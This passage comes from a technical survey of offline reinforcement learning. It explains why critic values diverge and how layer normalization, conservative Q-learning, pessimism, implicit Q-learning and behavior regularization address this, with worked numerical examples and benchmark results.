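Values grow faster in a deep network than in the one-weight example because the kernel grows along with the weights. Multiplying every weight in an L-layer ReLU network by c multiplies the output by about c to the power L. In a check on a three-layer critic, multiplying the weights by 5 multiplied the output by 124.99. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the theory predicts that values become infinite after a finite number of steps. For two layers, it predicts that the inverse of the value falls linearly to zero.

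Yue and colleagues tested this on a toy task in which an agent moves around a plane in eight directions and never receives a reward. The dataset held 100 random state-action pairs. A line fitted to steps 450 to 500 of training reached zero at step 605, and the network's weights and outputs became invalid numbers at that step. The forecast was exact, but they made it after the growth had settled into its final pattern, and for a much simpler task than controlling a robot.

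Most agents use the Adam optimizer, which rescales the gradients so that their size hardly affects the size of a step. The norm of the weights then grows by about η√P per step, where η is the learning rate and P is the number of weights, and the values of an L-layer network grow like the number of steps to the power L. On the D4RL tasks, the values of three-layer critics did grow roughly with the cube of the number of steps.

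SEEM also distinguished runs with different discount factors. In runs where SEEM was positive, the predicted values eventually exceeded one million. In diverging runs, the policy's actions were almost as large as the robot allowed, while the recorded actions were clearly smaller.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, found growth of a similar shape in agents that collect their own data but train on it several times per step. In all 72 diverging runs they examined, the values rose along a curve that bent downward on a logarithmic scale, as polynomial growth would. Extending the early climb as a straight line predicted the collapse too early, by a median of 32,000 steps on the Walker2d robot. Ranking runs by the speed of their early climb, measured at step 15,000 of 80,000, still correctly identified which of two runs would diverge first in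 78% of comparisons on Walker2d and 98% on Ant.

The theory of Yue and colleagues doesn't cover that setting, because new data keep changing the kernel. It also doesn't explain why the steady state arises, and it leaves out the moving average of the critic's past weights that most agents use to compute targets, which slows the feedback. In offline tests on reduced datasets, adding either a moving average or double Q-learning to DDPG improved its scores. But neither reliably prevents divergence, since every offline method that Yue and colleagues tested on small enough datasets showed diverging values.

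### Feature co-adaptation and DR3

An offline agent can also get worse while its values remain stable. In *DR3*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) connect this to the critic's features, φ(s, a), the outputs of its last hidden layer. The Q-value is a weighted sum of these features. The feature vectors of a recorded state-action pair and the next pair can develop a large dot product, either because they point in similar directions or because they are large. Kumar and colleagues call this feature co-adaptation.

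They trained critics in four ways on 1% of the recorded data from two Atari games. One learned the recorded returns directly, without bootstrapping. Another, called offline SARSA, bootstrapped from the action recorded in the next state. In both, the dot products leveled off at low values. The other two bootstrapped from an action sampled from an estimate of the behavior policy or, in Q-learning, from the action with the highest estimated value. Their dot products kept rising, even while the average Q-value under Q-learning stayed steady. Actions drawn from the behavior policy are typical of the data, so an action only has to be missing from the recorded sample for the problem to appear.

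Their explanation starts from the many settings of a large network's weights that fit the data equally well. Random noise in training makes the weights drift among these settings, toward those with a low value of

R = Σ [‖∇Q(s, a)‖² − γ∇Q(s, a) · ∇Q(s′, a′)]

where ∇Q is the gradient with respect to the weights. Ordinary regression has only the first term, which favors small gradients. The second favors similar gradients at successive pairs, and for the weights of the last layer, these gradients are the features. If (s′, a′) is itself in the dataset, enlarging its gradient also increases the first term. If it is not, the gradient can grow without that cost.

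Kumar and colleagues also proved that temporal-difference learning with fixed features does not converge if the sum of the dot products φ(s, a) · φ(s′, a′) is at least 1/γ times the sum of φ(s, a) · φ(s, a). The one-weight example meets this condition at γ = 0.99, since 1.2 is more than 1/0.99. The condition means that the diagonal entries of the matrix A add up to zero or more, so the two theories' conditions for training failure partly overlap.

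DR3 adds the dot products, multiplied by a coefficient, to the training loss, so that training reduces them. The table shows scores on 17 Atari games, averaged over training, with and without this penalty. REM randomly mixes many value estimates, and conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the values of unrecorded actions.

| Share of the data | REM | REM + DR3 | CQL | CQL + DR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
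| Random 1% | 4.0 | 16.5 | 43.7 | 56.9 |
| Random 5% | 25.9 | 60.2 | 78.1 | 105.7 |
| First 10% | 53.3 | 73.8 | 59.3 | 65.8 |

DR3 slowed the decline, but scores still fell from their peak with further training. It also helped CQL in AntMaze, where the Ant robot must navigate a maze. After three million training steps, the score on one medium-sized maze was 71 with the DR3 penalty and 16 without it.

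Yue and colleagues dispute this explanation. It assumes that the training error is close to zero, which they say is mostly untrue in practice, and it relies on noise, whereas self-excitation occurs without it. They also tried DR3 on an unstable AntMaze agent and found no real benefit, even after a thorough search for the best coefficient. But Kumar and colleagues did report small training losses in their Atari experiment, where DQN and CQL started from a good critic and deteriorated immediately. Atari also has only a few discrete actions, so no action is at the extreme of a range. The two groups were probably observing different failures, and Yue and colleagues' account fits best where actions are continuous and values explode.

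### What layer normalization does

If values diverge because the network responds too strongly to distant inputs, limiting that response should help. Layer normalization, or LayerNorm, takes the outputs of one layer for a single input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If a layer with three units produces 1, 3 and 8, the mean is 4, the standard deviation is about 2.94, and the normalized outputs are −1.02, −0.34 and 1.36. If it produces 10, 30 and 80, the normalized outputs are the same, so moving farther out in the same direction no longer makes them larger.

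Yue and colleagues show that, with layer normalization, the kernel between a given input and a distant one stays below a constant in a two-layer network. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single LayerNorm keeps the output of an infinitely wide network trained to convergence bounded, however far the input lies from the data. Their experiments with networks of ordinary width agree with this result.

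Bounded values don't guarantee that training converges. Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, worked out what else convergence requires. In the one-weight example, suppose the recorded action has feature b and the target action has feature a. The weight grows at a rate equal to the learning rate times the factor γab − b². With γ = 0.99, b = 1 and a = 10, the factor is 8.9, and a larger a increases it. If normalization keeps both features at 1 or below, the factor can't exceed γ²/4, or about 0.245. It can still be positive, but a small penalty that pulls the weights toward zero is enough to make it negative.

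Gallici and colleagues proved that with LayerNorm and such a penalty, a sufficiently wide network converges even on off-policy data and without a separate target network. In their experiments, LayerNorm was enough without the penalty on every problem except Baird's counterexample, a small problem designed to make learning diverge. They also point out that convergence doesn't make the values correct.

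Yue and colleagues compared several fixes on Walker2d data, using TD3 without a moving-average target. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights, did little to stop the divergence. WeightNorm, which separates the length of a weight vector from its direction, reduced it. LayerNorm kept both SEEM and the values stable. Adding a cloning term also lowered SEEM but tied the policy to the recorded actions.

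Diffusion-QL combines a critic with a policy that imitates the recorded actions. In one large AntMaze maze, a weak imitation term gave decent scores at first, but then the values diverged and performance fell to zero. With a strong term, the agent never got through the maze because the recorded routes were too poor. LayerNorm made the weak term work, and it raised the final score averaged over six mazes from 29.6 to 73.1, or to 80.8 when training also favored successful routes. Unmodified Diffusion-QL's best scores during training averaged 75.4, so much of the improvement came from preventing the later collapse.

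The benefit was also large when data were scarce. Yue and colleagues kept a random 1% of the transitions in nine robot datasets, which broke up the recorded episodes and left many next states without any recorded action. Adding LayerNorm to the critic raised CQL's total score over the nine tasks from about 50 to 300, and TD3+BC's from 70 to 228. A total of 300 is still only about 33 per task, while the best methods average over 90 on the full data, where LayerNorm made little difference.

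### Batch normalization, and the cost of stability

Batch normalization, or BatchNorm, adjusts each unit using its mean and spread over a batch of inputs. When Yue and colleagues tested it, SEEM was low at first but rose later, and the values oscillated. They suspected that this happened because BatchNorm shared statistics between two kinds of batch, one with recorded actions for the prediction and one with the current policy's actions for the target.

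Later results suggest that the earlier failure of BatchNorm came from how it was applied. CrossQ, an agent described in *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025), successfully uses BatchNorm in place of a target network, and Gallici and colleagues note that it computes the statistics from a mixture of datasets. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested BatchNorm in C51, a relative of DQN that predicts the distribution of returns. Computing the target with statistics from the current batch, instead of stored ones, reversed the damage. Over 26 Atari games, the best BatchNorm configuration ended with a higher overall score than LayerNorm.

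Normalization can also take other forms. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies agents that learn corrections to an existing policy. On a peg-insertion task, a critic without normalization failed almost completely, while critics that used LayerNorm or placed features on a sphere worked well. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) normalizes the critic's values by their scale in each batch. This stopped the actor and critic from amplifying each other, without changing the solution of the Bellman equation.

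But the stability that LayerNorm provides can come with lower returns. Bu and colleagues trained 32 pairs of Walker2d agents, one with LayerNorm and one without, using very wide critics (2,048 units per layer) and four updates per environment step. Their software stopped 17 of the agents without LayerNorm because of exploding losses or values, and none of those with it. In the 15 pairs where both agents finished, the median return was 84.8 with LayerNorm and 251.7 without. Limiting how fast values can grow may also slow learning when the growth is justified. The divergence also depended on the critics' width and the large training batches, since plain critics with 256 units per layer and smaller batches never diverged in 24 shorter runs, even with 16 updates per step.

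### Actions outside the convex hull

A critic with stable values can still give its highest score to an untried action. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) examines where such actions lie relative to the convex hull of the recorded actions, which contains all their weighted averages. If the recorded torques in some state are −0.6, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, then −0.2 is an untried action inside the hull, and 0.8 is outside it. The network has data on both sides of an action inside the hull but on only one side of an action outside it, where its estimates tend to continue the trend at the edge of the data.

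The researchers trained critics with offline SARSA and then searched for the actions with the highest predicted values. In a Hopper dataset, the recorded actions averaged 0.62 of the maximum possible size, while the highest-valued actions averaged 0.95 without LayerNorm and 0.94 with it. In a robotic-hand dataset and two maze datasets, the recorded actions averaged between 0.81 and 0.84, and the highest-valued ones averaged 0.98 or 0.99, with or without LayerNorm. Self-excitation cannot explain this preference for larger actions, because offline SARSA uses only recorded actions in its targets. LayerNorm limits how high the values can go, but they can still increase as actions move away from the recorded ones.

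The paper's method, PARS, adds two measures to TD3+BC with LayerNorm. One is to multiply all rewards by a large constant. This doesn't change which policy is best, but the network has to output large differences in value for small differences in input. According to the paper, the network therefore learns finer distinctions, and updating the values of recorded actions has less effect on the values of distant ones.

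They illustrate this with a function whose true value is proportional to the distance from the center of a square, using training data only from a disc in the middle. With LayerNorm, predictions outside the disc were noticeably lower at a scale of 100 than at a scale of 1. The lower predictions were wrong, since the true values keep rising toward the edges. The researchers accept such errors because a network has no information about the trend beyond its data, and an underestimate there at least keeps the agent among actions that the data covers.

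The other measure trains the critic on impossible actions, 100 to 1,000 times beyond the robot's limits, with the lowest possible return as their target. This encourages values to slope downward outside the data. Placing the penalized actions closer to the real range hurt performance, probably because the penalty then distorted the values of actions the robot can take.

With these measures and a small group of critics, PARS averaged 81.6 over eight AntMaze datasets, compared with 60.6 for the best of ten earlier methods. On the two datasets from the largest maze, it scored 66.4 and 51.4, while those ten methods scored at most 22.4 and 14.2. Methods designed specifically for reaching goals came much closer on these two datasets, and one scored 56.6 and 54.6. However, the penalty acts far outside the range of possible actions, so it does little to correct an overrated action that lies between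 recorded ones, such as the torque of −0.2.

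## Conservative Q-learning: pushing down the value of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), unlike PARS, penalizes actions that the robot can take. Kumar and colleagues proposed it in 2020. It adds a term to the critic's loss that lowers the values of actions the critic currently rates highly and raises the values of recorded actions. CQL leaves the policy unconstrained and lowers the values of unfamiliar actions, whereas BCQ stops the policy from choosing them.

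### The objective

CQL trains the critic to minimize

α(E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_D[Q(s, a)]) + ½E_D[(Q(s, a) − y)²]

where E stands for an average, D is the dataset and y is the usual target, r + γQ(s′, a′), with a′ taken from the current policy. The loss has three parts:

- The Bellman error, ½E_D[(Q(s, a) − y)²], keeps the predictions for recorded transitions close to their targets.
- The lowering term, E_μ[Q(s, a)], is the average value at recorded states of actions drawn from a chosen distribution μ. Minimizing it pushes those values down.
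- The raising term, −E_D[Q(s, a)], pushes up the values of recorded actions.

The coefficient α scales both the lowering and raising terms. If μ is the current policy and matches the behavior policy exactly, the two terms cancel.

Both terms use only recorded states, so an agent that reaches an unrecorded state when it runs gets no direct protection from the penalty.

In most of their experiments, Kumar and colleagues did not take μ from the actor. They chose the μ that makes the lowering term as large as possible, with a bonus for spreading probability over many actions. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), and the penalty becomes

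α E_D[log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in s. The log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum. In the example from the first section, the recorded action had a value of 10 and the untried one had 14. The log-sum-exp is log(e¹⁰ + e¹⁴) ≈ 14.02, so the penalty is 4.02α. The untried action has a weight of 0.98 in μ, and nearly all the downward pressure falls on it. If its value drops to 5, its weight drops to 0.007 and the pressure almost stops.

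With continuous actions, CQL can't sum over every action, so it estimates the sum from ten random actions and ten from the current policy, weighting each to correct for how likely it was to be drawn. The method needs no model of the behavior policy, and Kumar and colleagues implemented it by adding about 20 lines of code to existing agents.

### The update in a lookup table

A lookup table shows exactly how much each value changes. Let π_β be the probability that the behavior policy takes action a in state s, let π be the current policy's probability of taking it, and let μ equal π. The part of the loss that contains Q(s, a) is then

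α(π − π_β)Q + ½π_β(Q − y)²

Setting its derivative to zero gives α(π − π_β) + π_β(Q − y) = 0, so the new value is

Q = y − α(π/π_β − 1)

The learned Q-value of an action ends up below its target if the policy takes that action more often than it appears in the data, and above its target if the policy takes it less often.

Suppose a state has two actions. The behavior policy took the common one 90% of the time and the rare one 10% of the time, while the current policy does the opposite. With α = 1, the changes are

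Common action: −(0.1/0.9 − 1) = +0.89
Rare action: −(0.9/0.1 − 1) = −8

The current policy's expected value in this state changes by 0.1 × 0.89 − 0.9 × 8 = −7.11. The behavior policy's expected value changes by 0.9 × 0.89 − 0.1 × 8 = 0, so CQL penalizes the current policy only for departing from the data.

These changes come from one backup. The lower values then enter the targets of earlier states, where CQL subtracts another penalty. If every state had the same probabilities and γ were 0.9, the policy's estimated value would settle 7.11/(1 − 0.9) = 71.1 below its true value.

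### What the theorems bound

Kumar and colleagues first analyze a simpler loss without the raising term. The penalty on each action is then απ/π_β, which is never negative. By their Theorem 3.1, a large enough α keeps every Q-value at a recorded state at or below its true value. However, this loss underestimates values more than the loss with the raising term. In the example, the policy's expected value falls by 8.11 instead of 7.11 in one backup, and by 81.1 instead of 71.1 in the long run.

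Theorem 3.2 covers the loss with both terms. It bounds the policy's value, which is the average of the Q-values weighted by how often the policy takes each action, but it doesn't bound each Q-value separately. If the two-action state is the last in an episode, the targets are just the rewards, and the Q-value of the action that is common in the data ends up 0.89 too high. The policy's estimated value is still a lower bound, because the rare action's Q-value is 8 too low and the policy takes that action far more often than the common one.

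If the targets were exact, any positive α would guarantee this bound. Real targets come from a limited sample, and a few lucky outcomes can raise them. The penalty must outweigh this error, so the theorem requires a larger α when a state has few visits or when the policy is close to the behavior policy, which makes the penalty on the policy's value small. If the two policies are identical, the penalty is zero and no α guarantees the bound. In the earlier example of a gamble worth 1 on average, one recorded win would keep its estimated value of 10 if the policy gambled exactly as often as the gamble appears in the data.

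The log-sum-exp version penalizes a policy derived from the current critic, and the actor lags behind that policy. The lower bound in Theorem 3.3 therefore also requires the actor to stay close to it. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues trained the actor more slowly than the critic, usually with a learning rate of 0.00003 instead of 0.0003.

### Actions with no data, and neural networks

The tabular update divides by π_β, so it does not apply to an action that never occurs in a state. The loss for that table entry would be απQ, with no Bellman error to counter it, so minimizing it would lower the value without limit. Kumar and colleagues rule this out in their analysis by assuming that the data contain every action at every recorded state, which no dataset does when actions are continuous.

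A neural network links unseen actions to recorded ones through its shared weights. If a training step pushes down the value of an untried torque of 0.8, it may also pull down the value of a recorded torque of 0.2. The Bellman error and the raising term then push the recorded value back up, which can raise the untried value again. How far the untried value ends up falling depends on how the network generalizes, and we can't predict that from the tabular theorems.

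Kumar and colleagues' appendix extends the lower bound to function approximation in a weaker form. For a critic that is a weighted sum of fixed features, the bound holds only on average over the dataset's states. It also requires α to be large enough to offset any overestimate that arises because the features can't represent the true values. The result for neural networks covers one gradient step at a time and treats the network as linear in its weights during that step. Both proofs still divide by π_β, so neither covers actions with no data. The paper leaves a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

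### Estimated and true values

Kumar and colleagues therefore tested whether CQL underestimates values in practice. They trained agents on three Hopper datasets from D4RL and compared each critic's average estimate with the discounted return its policy achieved. The "medium" data come from a partly trained policy, the "mixed" data from several stages of training, and the "medium-expert" data from a partly trained policy and an expert. The table shows estimated value minus true value, so a positive number is an overestimate.

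| Hopper dataset | CQL | CQL without the raising term | Lowest of 20 critics | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | −7.48 | −156.70 | 885,000 | 4.32 |
| Mixed | −10.93 | −22.87 | 2,470 | 1,399.46 |
| Medium-expert | −43.20 | −151.36 | 24,050 | 65.93 |

Only the two versions of CQL underestimated the true value. Taking the lowest estimate of 20 critics, a form of pessimism discussed in a later section, still gave huge overestimates. BEAR keeps the actor close to the recorded actions, and its estimates were near the true value on one dataset but far too high on another.

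The raising term also improved the policy. Without it, the average return fell from 1,866 to 1,028 on the medium data and from 1,563 to 865 on the mixed data. Removing the term made almost no difference on the medium-expert data.

A separate measurement compared the value of the recorded action in each state with the highest value among randomly sampled actions. The recorded action usually had the higher value with CQL, but the best random action usually did with BEAR. On expert data, the gap under BEAR grew throughout training until the policy got worse. BEAR's constraint on the actor kept most bad values out of the targets but did not correct the critic's estimates of those values.

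### Benchmark results

For each dataset, the next table compares CQL with the best of five earlier methods: behavioral cloning, BEAR, two versions of BRAC (a method similar to BEAR), and soft actor-critic (SAC), an ordinary off-policy agent. Random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Dataset | Best earlier method | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 47.6 | 58.0 |
| Walker2d, medium | 81.3 | 79.2 |
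| HalfCheetah, random and expert | 53.0 | 92.5 |
| Hopper, random and expert | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| Walker2d, random and expert | 2.7 | 91.1 |
| AntMaze, medium-sized maze | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| AntMaze, large maze | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| Robotic hand with pen, human data | 34.4 | 37.5 |
| Robotic hand with pen, cloned data | 56.9 | 39.2 |

CQL's lead was small on most data from a single policy but very large on mixtures of random and expert behavior. A constraint that keeps the actor near the average behavior does badly on such mixtures, because half of that behavior is useless. CQL's critic can still learn which of the recorded actions are good. In AntMaze, the agent had to combine parts of different recorded routes, and only CQL made real progress in the larger mazes.

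The results for the robotic hand were weaker. On the cloned pen data, behavioral cloning clearly beat CQL, although the paper describes CQL as the only method to improve on cloning in these tasks. On the hand's other tasks, every method scored below 10.

CQL also helped on Atari, where QR-DQN and REM had collapsed with 1% of the recorded data. With that amount of data, CQL scored 14,012 in Q*bert, while the better of the other two scored 384. In Breakout the scores were 61 and 11. With 10% of the data, CQL was ahead in three of the five games, but REM did better in Seaquest and QR-DQN in Asterix.

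### The general principle of pessimism

CQL is one example of pessimism, which means lowering value estimates where data are scarce so that the agent avoids what it cannot judge. Jin, Yang and Wang (2021) give a general guarantee for this idea in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* They start from a penalty Γ(s, a) that is, with high probability, at least as large as the error in the estimated target for every state and action. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, handles tasks with a fixed number of steps, H. It begins at the last step and works backward:

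1. Estimate the reward plus the value of the next state from the data.
2. Subtract Γ(s, a), and replace any negative result with 0, since rewards in their setting are never negative.
3. Choose the action with the highest remaining value, and use that value in the targets for the step before.

The resulting policy falls short of the optimal one by at most

2 Σ E*[Γ(s, a)]

where the sum runs over the H steps and E* averages over the states and actions that the optimal policy would visit.

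A single decision shows why the bound depends only on the optimal policy. Suppose a recorded action has an estimated value of 10 and a penalty of 1, while an untried action has an estimated value of 14 and a penalty of 15. Subtracting the penalties leaves 9 and −1 (or 0 after step 2), so the agent takes the recorded action. In general, the chosen action's true value is at least its penalized value, which is at least the best action's penalized value. That is at most 2Γ below the best action's true value, with one Γ for the possible error in the estimate and another for the penalty. If the recorded action is the best, the agent therefore loses at most 2, however wrong the estimate for the untried action is.

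The guarantee requires good data only along the optimal policy's path. In a lookup table, Γ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded tries of an action. If the data miss part of the optimal path, Γ is large there and the guarantee becomes weak. Jin, Yang and Wang also proved that, in environments that are linear in known features, no algorithm can improve on this worst-case guarantee by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps. The rule of Liu and colleagues described earlier, which assigned a value of 0 to rare state-action pairs, is a simple form of the same principle.

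CQL's penalty depends on the ratio π/π_β, so it doesn't measure uncertainty in this way. At a fixed α, it is the same for ten visits to a state as for ten million. Kumar and colleagues describe a variant that divides the penalty by the number of times the action occurs. In the two-action example, the penalty on the rare action would fall from 8 to 0.08 after 100 visits to the state and to 0.0008 after 10,000.

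For neural networks, it is hard to find a Γ that covers the error. A common substitute is the disagreement between critics. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, subtract half the difference between two critics from their average, which gives the lower of the two estimates. They then shift the policy's actions toward higher values of this lower bound.

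### When the penalty is too strong

CQL penalizes departures from the data even when they would be improvements. Kumar and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest value under CQL maximizes the return in the environment described by the data minus α/(1 − γ) times a measure of the policy's distance from the behavior policy. In the two-action example, this distance is 11.1(p − 0.1)², where p is the probability of taking the rare action. At p = 0.9, it equals the 7.11 found earlier.

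Now suppose that the rare action really pays 5 more than the common one and that no later steps follow, so γ has no effect. An ideal policy would always take the rare action. CQL's policy instead maximizes 5p − 11.1α(p − 0.1)². With α = 1, the best p is 0.325, so the policy takes the rare action only about a third of the time. With α = 10, p is about 0.12, hardly more than in the data. The policy always takes the rare action only if α is 0.25 or less. But if the apparent advantage of 5 came from an error in the estimate, the same α would let the policy always take a bad action.

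In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021) tested CQL on data in which good actions are rare. They built datasets of one million transitions each for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, mixing random and expert data, and CQL's scores fell as the random share rose from 50% to 90%. This may be because the penalty in the tabular formula grows as an action becomes rarer in the data. Always taking an expert's action incurs a penalty of α(1/0.5 − 1) = α if that action makes up half the records in a state, but 9α if it makes up a tenth. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, though, because having fewer expert transitions also gives the critic less information about good behavior.

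Choosing α is difficult, so Kumar and colleagues let the algorithm adjust it in their robot experiments. They set a threshold τ for the gap between the log-sum-exp and the average value of the recorded actions. α rises while the gap is above τ and falls toward 0 while it is below. On one AntMaze dataset, this raised the success rate to 53%, compared with 21% when α was fixed at 5.

But the result depended heavily on τ. With τ = 2, α sometimes grew into the millions and drove Q-values down to about −1 million. This may be partly because the threshold is very strict. Hopper has three torques, each between −1 and 1, so even a critic that gave every action the same value would have a gap of log 8, or about 2.08, which is already above the threshold. With τ = 10, the penalty was too weak for some datasets of human demonstrations, and values diverged above 1 million. The researchers chose 5 or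 10, depending on the task, by checking the predicted values for recorded actions, which requires only the dataset and not the simulator. Very low values can also cause trouble if the agent later resumes collecting data, a problem that a variant called Cal-QL addresses.

### Weaker and more selective penalties

Zhang and colleagues responded by strengthening the raising term. They multiply it by 1 + δ, where δ is the smaller of a fixed limit and the policy's distance from the behavior policy. With a limit of 2, both actions in the running example gain 2 in value, so the policy's expected value falls by 5.11 instead of 7.11. The behavior policy's value, which CQL left unchanged, is now 2 too high. If the distance is below the limit, the penalty on the policy's value disappears, leaving no margin for errors due to a small sample.

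*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) instead makes the targets depend less on untried actions, so a smaller α is enough. Its method, CPQL, calculates targets from recorded five-step sequences. At each next state, it mixes the critic's value for the policy's action with the value from continuing along the recorded sequence. The parameter λ is the weight on the recorded sequence. In the first section's example, the target came out as 13.6 instead of 10. With λ = 0.5, it would be 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10) = 11.8.

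With repeated updates, CPQL learns the value of a mixture of the behavior policy and the learned policy. Kim and Oh prove a limit on how far this mixture can fall short of the optimal policy. Part of the limit is proportional to α and grows with the ratio of the learned policy's probabilities to those in the data. Raising α beyond what the lower bound requires can therefore weaken the guarantee.

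In tests on Walker2d, CPQL's scores varied less with α than CQL's did. Over 15 datasets for the three simulated robots, CPQL averaged 83.5 and CQL 67.3. Over six AntMaze datasets, CPQL averaged 66.3 and CQL 50.6, although CQL scored higher on one of them (84.0 to 68.6). Kim and Oh warn that longer targets can hurt performance when the recorded behavior is poor, because they tie the values more closely to that behavior.

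DOSER, from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, tries to distinguish good unseen actions from bad ones. It uses two diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, one trained on recorded actions and the other on recorded states. The method adds noise to an action or state and measures how well the model restores it. A large error marks the input as unfamiliar. When the policy proposes an unfamiliar action, DOSER does the following:

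1. A separate network, trained on the recorded transitions, predicts the next state.
2. If that state is unfamiliar, or has a lower estimated value than the state the best familiar action would lead to, DOSER treats the action as harmful and trains its Q-value toward the lowest possible return.
3. Otherwise, it treats the action as promising. The training target is then based on the value of the best familiar action plus the difference in value between the two predicted next states.

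These judgments also depend on extrapolation, because the network that predicts the next state has no data on the unfamiliar action. If it wrongly predicts that a torque will leave the robot upright in a familiar position, DOSER may reward an action that tips the robot over. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the accuracy of its models.

On nine datasets for the three robots, DOSER averaged 93.2 and CQL averaged 77.6. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of DOSER that penalizes all unfamiliar actions equally, and it averaged 91.6. Distinguishing good unseen actions from bad ones therefore added only 1.6 points on average, though it added 4.2 on one HalfCheetah dataset. On these datasets, at least, penalizing both kinds alike does not seem to be the main reason for CQL's lower scores. Most of the improvement came from DOSER's other differences. It penalizes only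 actions that it detects as unfamiliar, trains their values toward a fixed minimum so that they can't fall without limit, and computes its targets using actions typical of the data.

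## Learning only from recorded actions: implicit Q-learning and behavior regularization

CQL has to score untried actions during training to push their values down. A year after CQL, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never scores untried actions during training. Its targets use only the values of states, which it learns from recorded actions.

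### Expectiles

Offline SARSA also trains only on recorded actions, but it learns the value of the behavior policy, which averages over good and bad actions alike. To do better than that policy, an agent needs to know the value of the best recorded action. IQL approximates it with an expectile, a kind of average that gives extra weight to high outcomes. The τ-expectile of a set of outcomes x is the number m that minimizes the average of L(x − m), where

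L(u) = τu² if u is positive or zero, and (1 − τ)u² if u is negative

At τ = 0.5 both sides count equally and m is the ordinary mean.

Suppose the outcomes 0 and 10 are equally likely. The loss is lowest when the weighted errors on the two sides are equal, (1 − τ)m = τ(10 − m), which gives m = 10τ. With τ = 0.5 the expectile is 5, and with τ = 0.9 it is 9. As τ approaches 1, the expectile approaches the maximum, 10. If the high outcome is rarer, τ must be higher to get equally close to it. When 10 occurs only one time in ten, the 0.9-expectile is 5 and the 0.99-expectile is 9.2.

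### The value updates and the policy

IQL trains one network for Q(s, a) and another for V(s). Averaged over the recorded transitions, their losses are

For V: L(Q(s, a) − V(s))
For Q: (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²

V(s) moves toward the τ-expectile of the Q-values of actions recorded in s, and V(s′) replaces the maximum in the target for Q. In the first section's example, V(s′) is 10, the value of the recorded action, so the target is correct. The Q-network may still score the untried action at 14, but no target uses that estimate.

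Kostrikov and colleagues prove that V rises with τ, never exceeds the value of the best policy within the behavior policy's support, and approaches that value as τ goes to 1. The proof assumes that training minimizes both losses exactly. IQL therefore ranges from offline SARSA at τ = 0.5 to Q-learning restricted to the support as τ approaches 1.

A higher τ helped in a small maze where the data consisted of one optimal route and 99 random ones, and a quarter of all moves sent the agent to a random place. One method learned the behavior policy's values and used them for a single step of policy improvement. Its values faded too quickly with distance from the goal, and its policy was poor. IQL with τ = 0.95 came close to the true optimal values.

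The agent still needs a policy, but training an actor to maximize Q would again rely on Q-values for unseen actions. IQL instead uses advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which is behavioral cloning with each recorded action weighted by exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))). With β = 3, an action whose Q-value is 1 above V(s) has a weight of about 20, and one whose Q-value is 1 below has a weight of about 0.05. With β = 0, this is plain cloning. The policy does not affect the training of either value network.

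### Luck and good choices

A simpler design would drop V and apply the expectile loss directly to the targets r + γQ(s′, a′). In a random environment, however, those targets vary both because the behavior policy chose different actions and because the same action led to different results. A high expectile would therefore reflect lucky results as well as good actions.

Suppose a gamble pays 0 or 10 with equal probability, while a safe action always pays 7. With τ = 0.9, the simpler design values the gamble at 9 and ranks it above the safe action, although the gamble's expected value is only 5. Kostrikov and colleagues call this the problem of a "lucky" sample, and IQL uses two networks to avoid it. Q learns with the ordinary squared error, so its value for the gamble is the average result, 5. V then takes the expectile over actions only. If the data contain both actions equally often, V is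 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 6.8.

The repair depends on Q having enough results to average. If the data contain a single gamble and it won, Q will be 10, the same failure BCQL had. When recorded state-action pairs almost never repeat, as in the robot tasks, Q can average out luck only by averaging over similar pairs. If the network instead fits every recorded result closely, Q will be too high wherever the result was lucky, and a high τ will pull V toward those values.

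This is one reason to be careful with τ. Another is that a high τ makes the optimization harder. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.9 for AntMaze and 0.7 for the Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d robots. In an ablation in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), a high τ reduced IQL's total return by 16.2%. The best setting varies with the task and dataset, and *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) calls tuning it without access to the environment a key challenge.

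### BEAR and the difference between support and distribution

Behavior regularization still computes targets from the actor's own actions, but trains the actor to stay near the recorded ones. The definition of "near" varies by method. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) introduces BEAR, which is meant to keep the learned policy within the support of the behavior policy without copying how often the behavior policy took each action.

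Suppose the behavior policy chose uniformly among ten actions, one of which is clearly the best. A policy that always takes the best action stays within the behavior policy's support, so the critic has data on everything it does. But a strict requirement to match the behavior policy's distribution would make the agent keep acting at random, even though the data are good enough to learn from. A support constraint rules out only actions whose probability under the behavior policy is below some threshold ε, and the agent can choose freely among the rest.

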